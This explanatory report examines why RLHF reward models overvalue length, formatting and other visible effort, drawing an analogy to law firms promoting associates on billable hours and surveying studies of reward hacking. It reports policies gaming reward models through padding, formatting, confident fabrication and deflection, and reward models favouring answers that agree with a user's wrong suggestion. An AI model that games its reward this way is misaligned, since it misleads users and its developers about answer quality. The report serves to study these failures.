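# Why reward models overvalue visible effort: length bias and the economics of working hours

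## How preference training works, and what the comparison with working hours claims

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on human judgments about which of two answers is better. People cannot read every answer a model produces during training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, on a sample of these judgments and use it to score the other answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) found that these scores often rise with the length of an answer. Labour economists have found a similar pattern in firms that cannot easily judge their employees' work and promote them based on hours worked instead.

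Suppose someone asks an assistant whether a landlord may keep a deposit. One answer gives the rule, the main exception and the next step in 100 words. Another gives the same information in 200 words, adding headings, a restatement of the question and a summary. The reward model scores the longer one higher. Now suppose two associates at a law firm are equally skilled and draft equally good contracts, but one bills 2,400 hours in a year and the other 1,900, and the partners promote the first. *Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) describes large law firms that use billable hours in promotion decisions, with the result that associates work too much. The two cases look similar, but whether they have more in common depends on how preference training works.

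### From preference pairs to a score

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first take a model that has learned to continue text and fine-tune it on questions with good answers, so that it learns to answer questions. They then collect human comparisons of answers and fit the reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model by trial and error so that answers the reward model scores highly become more probable. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last step. The language model being trained is called the policy because it is mathematically a rule, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, that assigns a probability to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$.

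The raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two answers sampled from the model, and a rater's choice between them. Such choices are often easier to collect than answers written by experts, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

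$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two answers have equal scores, raters should choose each one half the time. If one answer leads by one point, raters should choose it about 73% of the time, and if it leads by two points, about 88%.

The reward model is typically itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Training adjusts it to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, it minimises

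$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt would change nothing. A score of 3 means that an answer is better than those that score 2, not that it is good in any absolute sense.

The formula also has no place for the rater's reasons. One rater may have preferred an answer because it was correct and another because it looked thorough, and the two choices enter the training data in exactly the same form. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as compression: accuracy, tone, completeness and safety all end up in one number. ("Reward hacking" is the field's usual name for gaming, which means raising an observed feature to raise the score without raising quality.)

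### What optimisation does with the score

In the last step the developers hold the reward model fixed and train the policy to score well, while charging it for moving away from where it started. Averaged over prompts, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

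Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes its coefficient $t$, which most papers write as $\beta$, as a price, because the policy can gain reward but is penalised for making answers likely that were unlikely under the starting policy. A reward model is reliable only on answers resembling the ones raters compared, and the penalty keeps the policy close to those answers. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

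The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{t}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for $r$ and put the result back into the objective. The objective then becomes $t \log Z(x) - t\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Nothing about $\pi$ affects the first part, and the second part is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

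So the new policy is proportional to the old one times $\exp(r/t)$, which multiplies the old odds between any two answers by $\exp\big((r_1 - r_2)/t\big)$. Suppose the starting policy is equally likely to give the short and the long answer about the deposit, and the reward model scores the long one 0.1 higher. Under Bradley-Terry, that gap means raters choose the long answer 52.5% of the time, a lean that nobody reading the data would notice. Singhal and colleagues set $t$ to 0.04 in their standard runs and 0.12 in a stricter setting. At the exact optimum, the long answer becomes about 12 times as likely as the short one with 0.04, and 2.3 times as likely with 0.12.

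These figures show the direction and rough size of the effect, but they are not a forecast, because practical algorithms only approximate the optimum. They also show how a small bias in a score can become a strong tendency in a model. As $t$ approaches zero, the policy concentrates entirely on the highest-scoring answers that the starting policy could produce.

Several variants keep the same mathematics. Developers can replace human raters with an AI judge. They can also skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs. The method of Rafailov and colleagues does this. It has the same optimum, and the reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities.

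A program assigns a verifiable reward by checking the result, for example by running tests on code or comparing a number with a known answer. Lambert contrasts two requests. One asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and the checker gives 1 for an answer of 77 and 0 for anything else. The other asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, which has no such check and needs a learned judgment of clarity and completeness.

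The objective above covers both cases, and only the source of $r$ changes, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes. Many developers of reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering, have dropped the KL penalty when training with a checker, which they consider harder to game than a learned score. Preference training is now one stage among several, but it still does much to shape the style of the final answer, and style gave the longer reply about the deposit its advantage.

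### The economist's terms

Economists analyse the law firm using a few standard concepts. The principal is the party that wants work done and sets the terms, here the partners. The agent is the party that does the work, here the associate. Private information is what the agent knows and the principal does not, such as how hard an associate is inclined to work when hours aren't counted. A signal is something observable, such as a year's billable hours, from which the principal draws conclusions about what it cannot observe. An equilibrium is a situation in which no party could do better by changing only its own behaviour. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. In one known as a rat race, associates all work longer than they or the firm would choose if ability and commitment were easy to see, but none of them can safely work less.

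In training, the developer is the principal, the policy is the agent, and the developer uses the reward model to evaluate the policy. Calling the policy an "agent" need not imply that it has wishes or plans. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) follow economists in treating behaviour "as if" it maximised something, which requires only that the assumption predict what the policy does. The formula for $\pi^*$ gives that reading some support, since it describes exactly which behaviour a given score encourages.

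Their paper makes a different economic comparison from the one with working hours. In their model, an agent divides a limited budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent puts less effort into the others than the principal would like. For each dimension they compute a distortion index, which is the weight the agent in effect acts on divided by the weight the principal places on it. When production conditions are alike across dimensions, an index above one for a scored dimension predicts too much of it, and length is one of their examples. This can happen even with a single agent whose abilities the principal knows. The comparison with working hours borrows a stronger idea, in which the principal uses the visible input to tell better agents from worse ones, and agents work more to avoid being mistaken for worse ones.

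### What "effort" can mean for a model

In this report, visible effort means features of an answer that suggest work and are easy to observe: its length, headings, lists, caveats and references. Current models produce a lot of it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, notes that GPT-6 Astra tends toward detailed, formatted responses with lists and tables, and includes a prompt for those who want plain paragraphs. This formatting isn't necessarily wasteful. According to the guide, its purpose is to make responses easy to scan, and a table can be the best way to show a comparison. Visible effort and useful content often occur together, which is much of why they are hard to tell apart.

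A person's hours at the desk, mental exertion and progress on a task are at least loosely connected, but the things we call "effort" in a language model can be completely unrelated to each other.

Effort can mean the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) shown to the reader. A reward model scoring a finished answer can detect this kind of effort most easily, and it is the closest equivalent to billable hours.

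Effort can also mean hidden computation. Reasoning models generate tokens that the reader never sees, from a few hundred to tens of thousands according to OpenAI's developer documentation, and OpenAI bills them as output. A setting called reasoning effort controls how many tokens the model generates this way. On the GPT-5 models, a separate setting called verbosity controls how detailed the visible answer is, according to an OpenAI help page. A user can therefore ask for a lot of computation and a short reply, or the reverse.

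Effort can also mean work that improves the answer, which is what people want but neither kind of token count measures. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, sampled 25 responses to each question from eight model variants on four mathematics and science benchmarks. They sorted the responses into five groups by reasoning length and compared the groups' accuracy. The average correlation between length and accuracy was −0.59. They also measured the share of tokens for which the model's prediction keeps changing until the last 15% or so of its layers. That share correlated with accuracy at 0.69. Because these correlations use five group averages, they look stronger than correlations between individual responses would. There were also exceptions to the negative relation with length. For one variant on a low reasoning setting, accuracy rose with length on three of the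 four benchmarks.

A long reasoning trace also doesn't show that the problem was hard. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested models on mazes and found that the number of intermediate tokens tracked difficulty only when the mazes resembled those in the training data.

Lambert, however, observes that training on verifiable rewards often makes responses longer, and that the added length correlates strongly with better performance. Both findings can be true. A model that has learned to reason at length can outperform its earlier self, even if the longest of its own responses are the ones in which it went wrong. For the comparison with working hours, this means that the relation between effort and quality depends on which effort is meant and what it is compared with.

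### The argument

The claim that reward models and law firms suffer from the same problem can now be put in five steps.

1. Quality is hard to judge. Raters and reward models cannot check everything that makes an answer good, and partners cannot directly see an associate's ability or commitment.
2. A visible input goes with quality. Longer answers tend to contain more of what the reader needs, and committed associates tend to bill more hours.
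3. Evaluators therefore pay for the input. The reward model gives length a higher score, and the firm gives hours a promotion.
4. Agents inflate the input. Training shifts the policy toward longer answers, and associates stay later at the office.
5. The result is wasteful, and the remedies used for long hours should apply to reward models too.

The last step combines two claims, that there is waste and that the remedies for it carry over from firms to training, and a reader can accept the first but doubt the second. There are three remedies: giving the visible input less weight, judging output directly, and capping or taxing the input. Each would act on a different part of the chain, so whether it carries over depends on whether that part works the same way in training as in a firm. The five steps are therefore tested separately, starting with what reward models overvalue.

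## Which visible features reward models overpay for

A reward model overpays for a feature when it scores the feature above what it adds to quality. A correlation between length and score can't establish this by itself, because longer answers are sometimes better. If the 200-word reply about the deposit had contained an exception that the 100-word reply left out, a reward model would have been right to score it higher. To account for quality, researchers can compare answers of the same length, change a feature while leaving the content alone, or use a stronger judge.

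### Length in the reward models of 2023

Researchers had noticed for some years that answers get longer during preference training, and mostly attributed this to the training algorithm. To investigate, Singhal and colleagues trained a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on each of three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains 19,600 human judgments of long answers to general questions. Stack contains pairs of answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange, with the more upvoted answer marked as preferred. For RLCD, a language model wrote both sides of each pair, one of them under an instruction such as to be unhelpful, so no rater compared the two.

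Answers got longer in all three cases, most of all on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 tokens to 230. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers into 20-token length bands and compared the policy before and after training within each band. A policy that had learned to write better answers would score higher at every length. On WebGPT, the gain within bands was 0.02 points out of a total gain of 0.82, or about 2%, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

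The extreme results need careful interpretation. The 2% for WebGPT is based on few comparable answers, because hardly any answers after training were as short as those before it. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the answers shorter, the share was 15%. On Stack, answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so the policy had little room to gain reward by making them longer.

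Singhal and colleagues then threw the reward model away and trained a policy on length alone. Their replacement reward was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which peaks when the answer reaches a target length $L$ (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack, 120 for RLCD) and takes no account of the question. A panel of simulated annotators, OpenAI models prompted to choose between two answers, compared the results with the starting model's answers.

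| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Correlation of reward and length among answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
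| Pairs in which the preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one everywhere. This doesn't seem to be fully explained by the simulated annotators favouring long answers. Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers to each prompt and kept the longest. On WebGPT and RLCD, these were longer than the answers of the policy trained on length, but they won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training on length without the KL penalty also did worse there than training with it, at 53% and 51%. The researchers hypothesise that the penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the policy reaches its target length by describing more. If so, rewarding length added some real content, and the learned reward added little beyond that.

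The last two rows of the table bear most directly on how reward models overvalue length. In WebGPT, raters preferred the longer answer in only about 56% of pairs, yet the scores from the reward model fitted to those pairs correlated with length at 0.72. These numbers measure different things and need not match, but the dataset with the weakest preference for longer answers produced the reward model with the strongest correlation. That model agreed with the raters on only 61.5% of held-out comparisons, so it had learned little besides length. Singhal and colleagues also followed individual pairs through training. In most pairs, the reward model gave the two answers similar scores. Where it scored one much higher, that answer was usually the longer one, even when the raters had chosen the other.

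#### Attempts to hold length down

Some of their countermeasures changed how the policy was trained, by raising the KL penalty, rescaling the rewards by a running average and spread, penalizing length, or excluding overlong answers from the updates. Answers were usually shorter than under standard training, though always longer than the starting model's, and the reward was always lower. In direct comparisons, the resulting policies beat the standard one between 41% and 49% of the time. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, and excluding long answers worked only on WebGPT. On the other datasets, the reward did not rise.

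Changing the comparisons had larger and less predictable effects. Singhal and colleagues balanced each dataset by discarding pairs until the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On Stack, this removed the correlation between length and reward. The policy then wrote 148 tokens on average, down from 203 at the start, and its answers beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely more accurate than chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though longer answers were no longer preferred more often in the data.

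Adding pairs in which an answer to the question beats an answer to a different question lowered the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.43 without reducing accuracy. The policies again had mixed results, doing better than standard training on Stack (58%), about the same on WebGPT (49%) and worse on RLCD (44%). Training only on the half of the pairs that were hardest for the reward model reduced accuracy on all three collections.

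These are small models by present standards, and in a side experiment a reward model of 13 billion parameters was only slightly more accurate. In another, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of which answer was less harmful, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. Refusals are short and usually harmless, which may explain the negative correlation. Training a policy on that reward didn't lengthen its answers. So even in 2023, how much a reward model favored length depended on the criterion used to compare answers.

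### Padded answers and recent reward models

Developers have since worked on the problem, and newer reward models treat length differently. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. One dates from 2023 and is built on the language model DeBERTa. The other four, three from the Skywork series and one from the research institute AllenAI, were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models pick the better answer.

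The length test uses school mathematics problems. For each problem, a Llama model wrote a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then expanded the correct answer to about 477 words by adding explanation and context. The reward model passes if it scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. If length doesn't affect its scores, it should pass equally often with the short and long versions of the correct answer.

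| Reward model | Passes, concise correct answer | Passes, padded correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The DeBERTa model has an extreme bias toward long answers. It does no better than chance when the answers are of similar length, but its accuracy rises to 84% when the correct answer is also the long one. All four recent models err in the other direction. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection and attribute it to training data that the developers had curated to remove the preference for verbose answers.

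The long answers in this test are padded on purpose, so the result is too narrow to show that length bias has reversed. Most readers would also mark down a padded answer, but they shouldn't mark it below a wrong one, and that is the error the test counts. A model with 8 billion parameters wrote the padding, so the rewritten solutions may also be worse in ways unrelated to length.

Fein and colleagues also tested ordinary answers. They had a small model write 64 answers to each question and measured the correlation between score and length within each set. For the four recent reward models, the correlations lay between −0.02 and 0.03 on school mathematics and between −0.06 and 0.13 on a general set of requests. Singhal and colleagues had found correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 with much the same measure, but they used different prompts and different models to write the answers. These newer reward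 models therefore hardly respond to length when it varies for ordinary reasons.

The correlation between score and length is a better guide to length bias when it is measured among answers to the same prompt than when all prompts are pooled. Across the whole of RewardBench 2, score and length still correlate at 0.27 to 0.47 in the recent models and at 0.61 in the DeBERTa model. But the training formula fixes only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt. If some prompts call for long answers and also happen to draw high scores, the pooled correlation rises without any bias. The figures for answers to a single prompt suggest that the plain preference for length has mostly gone from these models. At least in mathematics, a penalty on padding has replaced it, and this penalty is sometimes large enough to let a wrong answer win.

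Caveats are also visible effort, but the same reward models undervalue them. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of the correct answer to a factual or reasoning question, the share of cases in which the reward model scored it above a wrong answer fell by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. When both answers were wrong, the confident one usually scored higher, though users should want the opposite. Training a policy on these scores would therefore reward it for sounding sure.

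The remaining tests concern features unrelated to effort. Every model's accuracy depended to some degree on where the correct answer stood in a list of options. Scores also rose or fell slightly depending on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. The largest of these errors came from agreeing with the user. When Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer and added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt, the model favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

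### Lists, bold type and emojis

Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking lists verbosity, formatting, politeness and sycophancy as surface features that correlate with high scores but don't cause success at the task. Formatting is the easiest of these to isolate, because a program can remove it without changing the words. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested bold type, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone. They removed each feature from 200 answers that had it and asked a range of judges to choose between the two versions. A judge unaffected by the feature would pick each version half the time.

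GPT-4 Turbo, then widely used as a judge, picked the version with the feature 76% to 90% of the time for all six. The specialised models differed from one another. FsfairX, a standard reward model, picked bold type in 95.5% of pairs and emojis in only 15%. A Skywork model picked bold type in 99% and emojis in 97%. ArmoRM, which scores several aspects of an answer separately, picked bold type in 98% but picked versions with and without lists about equally often. When other researchers retrained FsfairX on data meant to remove several known biases, its rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

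Reward models learn some of these preferences directly from the comparisons they are trained on. In FsfairX's training data, bold type and lists are more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and emojis are less common. On a public site where people vote between two assistants, 39% of the winning answers contained a list, against 32% of the losing ones. That gap doesn't prove a bias, since the better assistants may also use more lists, so the pairs that differ in only one feature are stronger evidence.

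A reward model can learn such a preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every comparison containing lists or bold type from a collection and trained a reward model on the rest. It picked the answer with a list in 51% of test pairs. They then added pairs in which the only difference was that the preferred answer had a list. When these made up 0.14% of the data, the rate rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7%, which is at most about 500 pairs, it reached 77.5%. For bold type, 0.7% moved the rate from 57.5% to 88%. The added pairs were ideal for teaching the preference, because nothing else in them distinguished the two answers and they closely resembled the test. A model would learn more slowly from ordinary comparisons in which a list happens to coincide with a better answer. But real collections contain hundreds of thousands of pairs, and nobody checks them for chance patterns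 this small.

Policies trained on these reward models used more bold type and lists than before, even when the reward model's own training data had contained neither. The effect was stronger when the policy kept producing new answers for scoring during training than when it learned from a fixed batch. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the policy that kept producing new answers was about as biased as a policy trained once on 60,000.

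### Two reward models with different prices

These tests show which features raise a score. They don't show how much of the reward that a policy gains in training comes from such features and how much from better answers. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, built a testbed to separate the two. Their policies and reward models are small, with one to two billion parameters, and the main experiments cross a Qwen and a Llama policy with a Qwen and a Llama reward model. A "gold" reward, the average of two much larger reward models, stands in for true quality. With both scores expressed in standard deviations, the rent of an answer is

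$$\rho(x,y) = z_p(x,y) - z_g(x,y),$$

where $z_p$ is the score from the small reward model that trains the policy and $z_g$ is the gold score. Economists use "rent" for income that nothing of corresponding value stands behind. Over a whole training run, the share of the gain that is rent is

$$1 - \frac{\Delta z_g}{\Delta z_p}.$$

For example, if the small reward model's scores rise by 2 standard deviations and the gold score rises by 1.2, then 40% of the gain is rent. By the end of training, rent's share of the gain was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies. The gold score levelled off while the policies kept gaining reward for changes that no longer improved their answers but didn't make them much worse.

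The gold reward consists of two of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise padded and hedged answers. Some of what counts as rent here may therefore be error in the gold reward, especially for length. As a check, Wang and colleagues had two language models from an unrelated family compare answers, and these models agreed with the gold reward on 85% and 86% of pairs.

#### Length and formatting

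To estimate how much length contributed, they compared answers of different lengths to the same prompt from three training runs with different random seeds. They measured how rent rises with length among these answers and multiplied that by the growth in length over training. Length accounted for 14% to 30% of the rent. The share was highest for the Qwen policy trained on the Llama reward model, whose answers grew from 218 tokens to 847. These estimates are correlational and overlap with the effect of formatting, since answers with headings and bullets are often longer.

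This growth is odd because the training data did not favour length. The gold reward determined the preferred answer in every pair, and that answer was the shorter one 55.6% of the time. The small reward models and the gold reward also scored length almost identically on answers from the untrained policies. The small models rewarded length more than the gold reward did only on answers that the policies wrote during training, so a test on ordinary answers before training would have found nothing wrong.

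To measure other habits, Wang and colleagues used a program to strip one habit at a time from the finished answers, then scored what was left with both the small reward model and the gold reward. Formatting accounted for 35% of the rent when a Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model and 8% when a Llama policy did. Under the Llama reward model, formatting accounted for at most 4% and lists of external resources for about 5%. Concluding summaries mostly added more to the gold reward than to the small reward models' scores. Together, these habits and length explain up to half of the rent.

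#### Inventing and deflecting

Much of the rest comes from the claims in the answers. Wang and colleagues asked the policies 300 factual questions and 300 questions about studies, laws, novels and towns that do not exist, where the honest response is to admit being unable to verify the thing. The first two columns below cover the factual questions, and the last covers the questions about invented things.

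| | Correct | No answer | Invents details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| after training on the Qwen reward model | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| after training on the Llama reward model | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama policy before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| after training on the Qwen reward model | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| after training on the Llama reward model | 2% | 98% | 30% |

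The Qwen reward model favors confident specifics. When untrained policies answered questions about nonexistent things, it scored invented details about half to three quarters of a standard deviation above honest admissions. Wang and colleagues write that policies "learn to fabricate" under this reward model, which is a little strong. The policies already fabricated in 83% and 95% of cases before any reward training, and training on the Qwen reward model eliminated the exceptions.

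The Llama reward model changed behaviour far more. It rewards displays of diligence, and the policies trained on it mostly stopped answering factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer. Fabrication dropped sharply, but this doesn't look like a gain in honesty because correct answers also dropped, from 35% to 2% in the worse case.

Neither reward model's score depends on whether a claim is true. Answers that adopted a user's wrong suggestion scored about the same as answers that didn't, while the gold reward put them 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower. Despite this large gap, sycophancy did not increase in training, because the policies moved toward whatever scored higher than the alternatives, and going along with the user did not. This matters for the comparison with working hours, because a fault that an evaluator misses spreads only if the evaluator also rewards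 something that comes with it.

### Finished models

The testbed's models are tiny, and their reward models are weaker than those a company would use. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the same habits in three series of larger open models, Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, whose developers publish a version after each stage of training. The share of answers with formatting rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points, respectively, from the version fine-tuned on good answers to the version trained on preference pairs. It stayed flat in the final stage, which uses verifiable rewards. Some of that formatting surely helps the reader, so the rise doesn't measure how much training overvalues formatting. The timing does show that the habit starts in the preference stage, though these three series train on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model.

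In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured how much unnecessary text publicly used assistants produce. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short answer and counted the characters each of 76 assistants produced beyond that. The prompts are unclear messages such as a bare "help", questions with a one-word answer, and requests for a single line of code. When asked for the largest planet, one assistant replied with the name, while others added diameters, comparisons and a closing summary.

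As of the end of 2025, the tersest assistant was GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023, with about 23 excess characters on the index. GPT-5.2 had 87, and scores varied about tenfold across all the assistants. Newer models tended to be wordier, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21, so age explains about 4% of the differences. Assistants also differ in which replies they pad. GPT-5.2 typically added 21 characters to a line of code and 190 to its reply to an unclear message, while GPT-4.1 mini added 155 to the code and 30 to the reply.

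This benchmark doesn't show where the words come from. A developer may want explanations around a line of code, and the fine-tuning examples may have contained them before any reward model scored an answer. The benchmark does rule out a pressure toward length that affects all assistants equally, and the tests of reward models also suggest that the pressure isn't uniform.

The third step of the argument, in which evaluators reward "the input", therefore needs correcting before anyone compares it with a law firm. Billable hours are a single quantity, and partners and associates both know that it counts. A reward model overvalues a set of features that is hard to predict, and length is only one of them. The Qwen and Llama reward models in the testbed learned from the same comparisons and were equally accurate on pairs they hadn't seen, at 79.8%, yet one rewarded invented facts and the other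 rewarded advice on where to look. A developer who wants to discount or penalize the visible input first has to find out what it is, and has to do so again for the next reward model.

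## Why a judge treats effort as evidence of quality

Most people who ask whether a landlord may keep a deposit can't tell whether the answer gets the law right, but they can see how long it is. If longer answers are better on average, they can reasonably give length some weight. How much weight depends on how well they can judge the answer itself.

### How much weight effort deserves

Suppose the quality $q$ of answers has mean 0 and variance 1. A judge reads an answer and forms an impression $s$, which equals quality plus noise with variance $v$. The judge also observes effort $e$, which equals quality plus noise with variance 4. Effort is then a weak guide, with a correlation of about 0.45 with quality. If everything is normally distributed and the two kinds of noise are independent, the best estimate weights each piece of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by its noise variance:

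$$\hat q = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\,s + \frac{1}{4}\,e}{1 + \frac{1}{v} + \frac{1}{4}}, \qquad \text{so the weight on effort is} \quad \frac{1/4}{1 + 1/v + 1/4}.$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for what the judge knows before reading anything, namely that the average answer has quality 0.

| Noise in the judge's own reading | Weight on the reading | Weight on effort | Cut in expected squared error from using effort |
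|---|---|---|---|
| $v = 0.25$ | 0.76 | 0.05 | 5% |
| $v = 1$ | 0.44 | 0.11 | 11% |
| $v = 4$ | 0.17 | 0.17 | 17% |
| The judge can't read quality at all | 0 | 0.20 | 20% |

The harder it is to judge quality directly, the more a judge should count effort as evidence of it. A housing lawyer can nearly ignore the length of the answer about the deposit, while a tenant who reads it with $v = 4$ should give length as much weight as their own impression.

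The independence assumption is easy to violate. A rater who finds a long answer impressive while reading it, then gives it extra credit for being thorough, counts the same evidence twice. The calculation also assumes that nobody exaggerates their effort to get a better rating. Once agents respond to the weight placed on effort, the best weight changes.

### Three sources of overvaluation

Even a judge who gives effort the right weight overrates some answers. With $v = 4$, padding that adds one unit of effort and no quality raises the estimate by 0.17. The judge is still right on average, because underrating good short answers offsets overrating padded ones. These errors occur because the judge applies a real correlation between effort and quality to answers where it doesn't hold. Raters can add to the overvaluation by giving effort more than the best weight, and the reward model can then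 add more by giving effort more weight than the raters' choices justify.

Each source requires a different test. To check whether length and quality are truly correlated, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from preferences, such as a count of errors. To find a rater's shortcut, they can show raters the same content at two lengths. To find a shortcut in the reward model, they can give it the same pairs and see whether it favors length more than the raters did.

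#### Is the longer answer really better?

Visible effort often is evidence of quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes a way to remove length bias, notes that people typically rate thorough explanations with supporting evidence above brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for more detail. The true correlation between length and preference may therefore not be zero.

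*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs generated at several levels of quality, and the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. Human annotators picked the better output only 66.9% of the time, so they would have done much better by always choosing the longer one. Twelve of them later judged pairs that compared the original excellent output with a new, longer output of a lower grade. *JudgmentBench* acknowledges that even this design can't isolate length, because the longer text may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating it to reach a word count may change its quality in other ways.

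In medicine, the correlation between effort and quality can fail on safety, where it matters most. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), answers that won pairwise comparisons on clinical questions were systematically longer than those that lost. But the answers that did better in these comparisons tended to do worse on the safety-critical parts of a separate rubric. Length was a poor guide to safety, though it may still have correlated with other qualities that readers value.

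#### Raters and reward models on the same pairs

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between human and model judgments. For each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three general-purpose language models judged the same pairs.

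Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with the human choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so people mildly disliked what the reward model favoured. But the results varied widely between features. The reward models' preference for lists was close to that of the human judges. They seem to have learned a real human preference here, since annotators in a sample of their training data had chosen the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer was structured. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from those of the human majority more than half the time.

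The result for length is less clear. The models chose the longer version about 60% of the time, and Bharadwaj and colleagues report substantial disagreement between the models and people. But their rewrites changed more than length. One turned a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise into a stiff, technical one that also recommended 30 minutes a day. People who rejected it may have disliked the prose. The human judges were also newly recruited, so they may not share the tastes of the people who labelled the training data.

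Other evidence suggests that reward models can favor length more than their raters do. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF greatly amplified a slight length skew in the preference data. Singhal and colleagues also found length bias with RLCD, where no rater had compared the answers, so a human shortcut can't be its direct cause. The answer pairs did, however, contain a length skew that the reward model could learn from.

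This evidence is not enough to determine exactly how much each of the three sources contributes to length bias. That would require giving the same pairs of responses to raters and to a reward model trained on those raters' choices, and checking the quality of the responses separately.

### The effort heuristic

In *The Effort Heuristic*, psychologists Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) studied the rater's shortcut outside AI by keeping a piece of work the same and changing only what people heard about the time it took. In their first experiment, participants rated a poem more highly, and thought a magazine would pay more for it, when they believed the poet had spent 18 hours on it instead of 4.

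In the second experiment, participants compared two abstract paintings by the same artist. Half of them heard that one painting had taken 4 hours and the other 26, and the rest heard the reverse. Participants tended to prefer the painting they thought had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the hours as much as novices did, although the formula predicts that people who can judge quality better will rely on them less. The experts may have been no better at judging these paintings, or they may have used effort out of habit.

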